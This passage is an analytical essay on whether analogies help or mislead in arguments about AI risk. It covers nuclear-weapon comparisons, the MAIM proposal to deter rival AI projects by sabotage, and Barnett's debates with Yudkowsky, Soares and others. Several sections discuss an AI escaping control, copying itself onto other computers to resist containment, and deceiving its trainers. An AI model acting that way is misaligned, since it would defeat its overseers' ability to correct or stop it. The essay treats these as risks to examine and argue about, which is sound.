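Other people use nuclear weapons to describe how large an AI catastrophe could be. In a survey reported in Stanford's AI Index for 2023, 36 per cent of language processing researchers thought that artificial general intelligence could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Russell uses nuclear physics to make a point about timing. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of releasing the atom's energy as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about Rutherford's dismissal in the newspaper the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the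 nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that eminent experts can be wrong about what is near, but it can't be used to predict when any development in AI will happen.

In policy debates, people usually compare AI to nuclear weapons to support one or more of four claims: that everyone loses in a catastrophe, that the technology will spread, that states can deter one another, and that international inspection could work.

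Hinton's claim that everyone loses is true if AI escapes human control. But governments have to believe this could happen before they see a shared interest in preventing it. Each nuclear power could see what the other side's missiles would do to it. A government that expects to keep control of its AI, however, may think it can win the race, and then it has no reason to think that it and its rival face the same danger. The shared interest Hinton describes therefore depends on evidence that a takeover is likely, which the nuclear comparison can't provide.

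Nuclear weapons and AI are only partly alike in how they spread. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, and control efforts have concentrated on the few plants that make them. Training the most capable AI similarly needs many advanced chips, which few companies can supply. But anyone who obtains a trained model's parameters can copy them as easily as any other file, which is impossible with plutonium. Better chips and algorithms also keep reducing the resources needed to reach a given level of ability. Export controls on chips may therefore delay a rival's first powerful system, but they can't do much to prevent the copying of one that already exists.

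Russell draws the same contrast for small armed drones that choose their own targets. He thinks they could kill millions of people and would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons, because they don't require a large military industry. He points out that a Turkish model had already reached armed groups in Libya.

Deterrence applies even less well to AI. A nuclear state can threaten devastating retaliation because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. A state can't easily show a rival how powerful its AI is, and an enemy could destroy the data centres that run it. A warhead also does nothing until someone launches it, so deterring the government is enough to prevent its use. But if an AI acts against its own government's wishes, threatening that government won't stop it.

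Hinton himself was doubtful about inspection. He told CNN that he hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause because Chinese researchers wouldn't stop if American ones did, and because "it's very hard to verify whether people are doing it". Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, which use a lot of electricity. They would find it much harder to learn what the computers inside were training, and would be very unlikely to find every copy of a finished model.

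AI inspectors would also have to allow most of what they saw. In NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025), an interviewer asked Hinton whether he would stop AI development altogether if he could. Hinton said he didn't know, because AI is "not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things", and could do tremendous good in healthcare and education. Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, since the same plants can enrich uranium for power stations and for bombs.

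### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is one detailed attempt to base a policy on the comparison. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

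If one country tries to build an AI powerful enough to dominate all the others, its rivals stand to lose whether it succeeds or builds a system it can't control, so they have good reason to stop the project. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A country that expects this response has little to gain from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. They want to make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material.

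Despite its name, MAIM works differently from mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That arrangement is stable because the weapons needed for retaliation would survive. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a project before it is finished, which is stable only if the project can't survive sabotage. A closer precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop a weapons programme early. This precedent is less reassuring because a government that expects such a strike can hide or fortify its next site.

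Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the plan in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a state might not know when a rival's AI project had come close enough to success to justify an attack, or whether sabotage would delay it for long. If the threshold is vague, one side may strike too late, or may start a war by attacking an ordinary commercial project. Bombing a data centre also leaves any copies of the model stored elsewhere intact, so the developers could resume work once they found enough chips.

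Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence is better than the alternatives. That could be true even if deterrence over AI only loosely resembles the Cold War. An unreliable threat of sabotage may still be safer than a race in which nobody expects interference, as long as governments can agree in advance on what would provoke an attack and tell when a rival is close to doing it.

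## Whether arguments about AI can do without analogies

Barnett asks people to stop basing arguments on analogies, but not to give up analogies altogether. Some of his readers doubted that anyone could do even that, and cited his own post as their first example.

### Barnett's picture of future AI

Near the end of the post, Barnett says he expects that as AIs match and then slightly exceed human intelligence, they will be "born directly into our society" to fill "largely human-shaped holes in our world". He expects them to share many of our concepts because they learn from our data, to work with people everywhere, and to befriend hundreds of millions of them. People will inspect and select AIs and directly engineer their behavior. He also expects progress to be incremental and regulation to increase dramatically.

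Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong commenter, replied that Barnett's passage makes an unstated comparison with children. Readers who have children in mind will find it reassuring that AIs will be everywhere and talking to everyone, because time with family and neighbours usually helps children turn out well. The same sentence would sound alarming if the passage had first described AIs as incomprehensible minds that learned from an internet full of manipulation. Saying outright that AIs are like children at least shows critics which assumption to attack. Ruthenis thought a hidden comparison was worse because readers may mistake it for a technical argument.

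Barnett answered that he had made the picture deliberately evocative and had kept it apart from his argument. He then said so more bluntly in a paragraph he added to the post. This means he did not contradict himself. Most of the passage also still makes sense without the word "born", since its claims about AI could be true or false whatever children are like. The friendship is more doubtful because, as Ruthenis hinted, a chatbot can provide friendship without being anyone's friend.

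On the Effective Altruism Forum, David Manheim objected to Barnett's description of his picture of future AI as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Extrapolating means comparing future AI with present AI, usually without giving reasons why the two should be alike, and Manheim called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". Calling the extrapolation "straightforward" also assumes that a straight line is more natural than a curve or a jump. A commenter on Barnett's earlier quick take had likewise accused him of using the analogy that future AI is like today's language models "but better". The commenter guessed that developers would train future AIs in some quite different way.

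Manheim is right that forecasters always carry something over from cases they have seen. But companies build each new model largely with the methods that worked for the last one, and nothing similar connects AIs to aliens or chimpanzees. A trend also yields predictions with dates, which Manheim wanted to see more of and which people can check later.

### Explaining AI risk to the public

Ruthenis then asked Barnett for an argument about AI risk that contains no analogies and is also short, vivid and clear to a newcomer. He suspected that none exists. He said that specialists already argued directly, and that for every short tweet in which Yudkowsky compares a chatbot to an actress, there is a very long one setting out his model of misalignment. Leong agreed that most people need something concrete, and thought giving up analogies would be "a losing strategy".

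Barnett offered no such message because he thought his narrow point could stand without one, but writing one isn't obviously impossible. For example, "Companies train AI by rewarding answers that score well, and they can't yet tell whether a system wants to help or only wants the score" is short and doesn't compare AI to an animal. It is less vivid than the image of a chimpanzee tearing off someone's face, and a strict critic could object that "wants" borrows from human minds.

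One defender of analogies cited a book's argument that nobody can think without them, because even "AI runs on computer chips" makes a listener recall other things that run on chips. If every familiar word counts as an analogy, nobody can avoid them, but Barnett was objecting only to conclusions that depend on a likeness.

Psychology offers some support for his worry about listeners. Gentner (2025) writes in *Analogy* that an analogy prompts people to carry further inferences from one case to the other. This makes analogies good for teaching, but it also means that someone who learns from the example of a chimpanzee that appearances can deceive may also expect rage from AI. Barnett would still need to show that these extra inferences are usually false, which Gentner's point doesn't establish.

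### Different points from the same comparison

A LessWrong commenter argued that it makes no sense to call a comparison good or bad in itself. Nora Belrose had compared language models to mattresses, a physics textbook compares electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared a woman to a summer's day. The fact that you can't sleep on a language model is irrelevant to Belrose's comparison. Future AI will be like aliens in some ways and unlike them in others, so that comparison should be judged by whether the two are alike in the respect that the speaker's argument needs.

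Barnett broadly agreed, but he still thought readers were selective about which comparisons they attacked. The commenter granted that some readers vote down anything that isn't pessimistic enough. He suggested that both sides stop policing what people compare AI to and instead argue about the points those people are making.

The same disagreement came up over pandemics. Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that germs are a poor guide to AI. Germs attack bodies, which change little and have evolved defences, whereas AI could also do harm through computer systems, governments and the economy. Laboratories have safety rules and doctors know where to report an outbreak, but when Manheim wrote, AI developers had no equivalent. A commenter called Steve objected that Manheim seemed to treat the similarities minus the differences as a meaningful total.

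Manheim defended his post, but he then accepted only narrow comparisons, for example that AI can spread between countries as nuclear weapons technology can. He rejected sweeping ones, such as the claim that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens. In practice, his position is close to Steve's.

### What makes an analogy good

Philosophers of science have tried to say what such a judgement requires. Mary Hesse (1966) set out an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Reading across gives the likenesses between the two cases, and reading down shows how the features of a single case are connected. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains, she set three conditions for an acceptable argument:

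1. The two cases share some observable properties.
2. In the source, the shared features are causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the properties and causes that are essential in the source.

In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) relaxed these conditions, partly because some good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha requires a clear connection of some kind in the source between the shared features and the inferred one. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between source and target.

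Barnett's list of ten includes a good case to try this on, Carlsmith's remark that AI is like an engineered virus which gets harder to contain once it is out. Spelled out, the argument might run:

1. A virus copies itself, and each infected person can infect others.
2. The number of places where health workers must look for it therefore keeps growing, which makes it harder to contain.
3. An AI may be able to copy itself onto other computers.
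4. So an escaped AI may also become harder to contain as time passes.

The second step states the connection, so a critic can check it for a critical difference. A virus needs only living cells, which are everywhere, while a large AI model needs powerful chips, which are scarcer and have owners who might notice. A defender could answer that an AI might rent the chips or run a smaller version of itself. Manheim's observation that AI can attack more than bodies matters a great deal for regulation but is irrelevant here.

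The argument no longer needs the comparison with a virus. It claims that anything able to copy itself gets harder to remove as the copies multiply, and it leaves open how easily an AI could find computers to run on. Both points can be argued about AI directly. Aristotle gives a similar example. To argue that Athens shouldn't fight Thebes because Thebes suffered from fighting Phocis, one has to assume that war against neighbours is bad. Once that premise is stated, people can argue about it, and the war with Phocis becomes one example among many.

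The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that an inference by analogy is only as good as the fact that warrants it. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that there were mountains. He was right because light and shadow work the same way there as on earth. Physicists once inferred, from similarities that looked just as good, that light waves must travel through a medium as sound waves do, and they were wrong. Norton argues that textbook warnings against "false analogy" wouldn't have helped them, because such warnings are useful mainly to people who already know the answer. He quotes the logician Stanley Jevons, who gave much the same advice in 1879 as Barnett did in 2024, that we should never "rest satisfied with mere analogy" but try to find the general laws.

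But an analogy can be useful before anyone has proved the connection. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and guessed at a thirteenth, that metal points would attract it. He knew of no cause linking the twelve to the thirteenth, and he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Darwin thought the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but that was enough to make the theory worth investigating.

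The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the standard that an idea deserves a closer look from any claim about how probable the idea is. Barnett's contrast between the possible and the plausible omits this standard. An analogy with evolution may have been a good reason to start looking for misalignment when there were no capable AI systems to examine, even if it couldn't show how likely misalignment was. Kenny Easwaran points out in *By Parallel Reasoning*, a review of Bartha's book, that people typically turn to analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments.

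### How far an analogy should move a listener

An invented example shows how selective choice affects an analogy. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will be dangerous, and a speaker then offers a comparison that suggests danger. If speakers are twice as likely to find such a comparison when the danger is real as when it isn't, she should raise her estimate to 33%. Doubling her initial odds of 1 to 4 gives 2 to 4, or one chance in three.

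Now suppose the speaker was determined to find something alarming to compare AI to. He had the whole animal kingdom, mythology and military history to search, so he would have found something whether or not AI was dangerous. His comparison is therefore no evidence of danger, and she should stay at 20%.

This is Barnett's complaint about selection in its strongest form. Because of the speaker's motives, the listener learns nothing from the fact that he found a comparison, though the comparison may still be correct. She can still learn something if he states the connection, because she can check whether it holds for AI regardless of how he found it.

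The comparisons to a chimpanzee, a lion cub, a tiger cub and a dragon all illustrate the same point, that a creature that behaves well while weak may not do so once it is strong. Together they should move her about as far as one of them would, whereas four independent comparisons of this strength would take her from 20% to 80%.

Leong suggested that writers pair their favourite analogy with a plausible rival and explain why theirs is closer or where AI falls between the two. In the example, an equally good reassuring comparison would halve the odds and return the listener to 20%. But pairing works only if the writer picks a strong rival. Leong praised Wiblin and Cotra for discussing Google Maps alongside the chimpanzee, but Barnett had already dismissed the Google Maps comparison as out of date. The public spreadsheet *analogy bank for ai safety* addresses this by letting anyone submit an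 analogy or a point for or against an existing one.

Reference classes are open to the same abuse. An optimist can class AI with new technologies, most of which people learned to make safe, while a pessimist can class it with the arrival of more intelligent species, which tended to go badly for the others. LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that a reference class is good to the extent that nobody can counter it with another, and that a disputed one is just an analogy. The commenter ranked analogies as weak evidence, below models and uncontroversial reference classes, though often a good first step towards a model. The commenter added that optimists play reference class tennis too, and gave Yann LeCun's comparison of AI to ballpoint pens as an example.

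Yudkowsky has proposed a stricter test, under which reasoning is an analogy if the new case differs from the examples more than they differ from one another. Someone who predicts how late they will buy Christmas presents this year from how late they were in earlier years is clearly not using an analogy by this test. Another forum user replied that even this prediction takes some judgement, since this year might be different, so the difference between analogy and other reasoning is one of degree. The test is still hard to pass for arguments about AI, because a superintelligent AI would probably differ from cars and aeroplanes far more than those differ from each other, and human evolution is a single example rather than a class.

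### When there is something better to look at

Analogies also lose value as direct evidence comes in. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) illustrates this with war casualties. Most wars have fewer than a million, so it is reasonable to start by expecting the same of the next one. But it would be absurd to estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine this way, because almost any evidence about that war would count for more. Similarly, the essay argues, the comparison with evolution may have been worth including in a best guess about AI in 2005, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave on unfamiliar inputs.

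The essay's author admits that such a comparison misled them. In 2015 they thought any AI that behaved even remotely intelligently would probably have easily observed goals, as intelligent animals do. Chatbots later held intelligent conversations without showing much sign of goals.

The war example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the essay draws from it. The AIs that frighten Yudkowsky and Soares don't exist yet, so they correspond to the next war, while today's models correspond to the most recent wars. Recent wars are a better guide than all the wars in history, but the next one may still be different. Evidence from current models should therefore outweigh the analogy to evolution, but it doesn't settle the matter, and its value depends on how closely future systems resemble current ones.

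Barnett also rejects the common fallback that a poor argument can still be a good explanation. If the comparison with evolution isn't accurate enough to support the conclusion, listeners who feel they now understand AI are mistaken. When a friend asked him for a better analogy, he had none. Rockets in space don't move like anything in daily life either, so students have to learn how they do move. In a footnote, he concedes ("Mea culpa") that the war example is itself an analogy.

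### Barnett's own analogies in 2025

In a harsher version of his complaint from November 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables where it needs evidence. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter on training spends roughly 800 words on two alien creatures observing Earth and over 1,400 on a made-up company, but cites almost no research on real models. Barnett and his colleagues argued that the book's theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs, and they compared the approach to theology.

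Yet Barnett and his co-authors use several comparisons of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence of friendly motives because many different goals could lead an AI to act nicely. Barnett and his co-authors reply that many goals could also lead a coworker to bring in homemade cookies, including poisoning the office, but nobody believes the coworker is trying to poison people without specific evidence.

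The coworker analogy is a fair test of the reasoning, since it shows that a list of possible motives proves nothing by itself. But we trust the coworker because we have long experience with people and their baking. She also wasn't trained repeatedly until she produced cookies, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares discount a chatbot's friendliness because it was trained to act that way. By Bartha's standard, this is a critical difference.

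Their second comparison is with genetic engineering. If people made their descendants cleverer over many generations, those descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else easily, but there would be many chances to notice and correct problems along the way. These enhanced humans are hypothetical, as were the dragons that Barnett and his co-authors dismissed. They do explain why the comparison should apply to AI, which is that gradual growth leaves time for correction. But a human generation takes decades, and AI companies release new models within months.

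Microsoft is their best example. Nobody could easily switch it off, and it couldn't easily take over the world. This one real case is enough to show that there are degrees of power between a tool and a conqueror. It can't show how long AI will remain at those middle levels, or whether people will use the time well. Two years earlier, Barnett had included Cotra's comparison of AI to the Coca-Cola Corporation in his list of ten.

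None of this refutes the essay, whose main argument is about how training works. But the essay could have made its points about friendliness and gradual growth without the comparisons to cookies and enhanced humans, and it evidently includes them for the same reason other people use analogies, which is that they are useful.

Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay rejected its demand for experiments. One argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter reasoned that if a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a more capable AI might think of it too, even if no current model can. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss the set-up as artificial.

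Theoretical arguments can be good, but they are no more certain than their premises, and the main premise here, about what training puts into a network, is factual. Barnett and his co-authors ask only that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory have some support from evidence, and they say it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence. Their charge that the theory can't be tested is harder to defend, because they also write that it would "most naturally" lead us to expect AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If that is a failed prediction, the theory was testable. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they never expected weak systems to reveal such plans, which makes their view inconvenient to test but not false.

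### The 2024 picture in late 2026

Barnett's own picture can be partly tested. He was right that many people would use AI, since more than a billion now do, but it is harder to count how many of them regard it as a friend.

Progress has been fast but incremental in the sense he meant, as no single super-powerful agent has suddenly appeared. Epoch AI, his former employer, combines many benchmarks into a single index, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend, scoring five points above the previous record.

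Regulation has increased too, though "dramatically" would overstate it. As The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required safety frameworks and incident reports from AI developers since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. These requirements narrow one of the differences Manheim saw between AI and germs. New York's law covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

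These successes do little to show that Barnett is right about the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that mass use, steady progress and modest regulation would come before things go wrong, so a listener with the 20% estimate should hardly change it. Barnett's prediction that engineering would directly determine how AIs behave is more informative, because Yudkowsky and Soares deny it. Barnett and his co-authors can point out that models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5. But when Anthropic trained on cases like those in its misbehaviour test, the gains didn't carry over to separate audits, so developers' control was less direct than Barnett had predicted.
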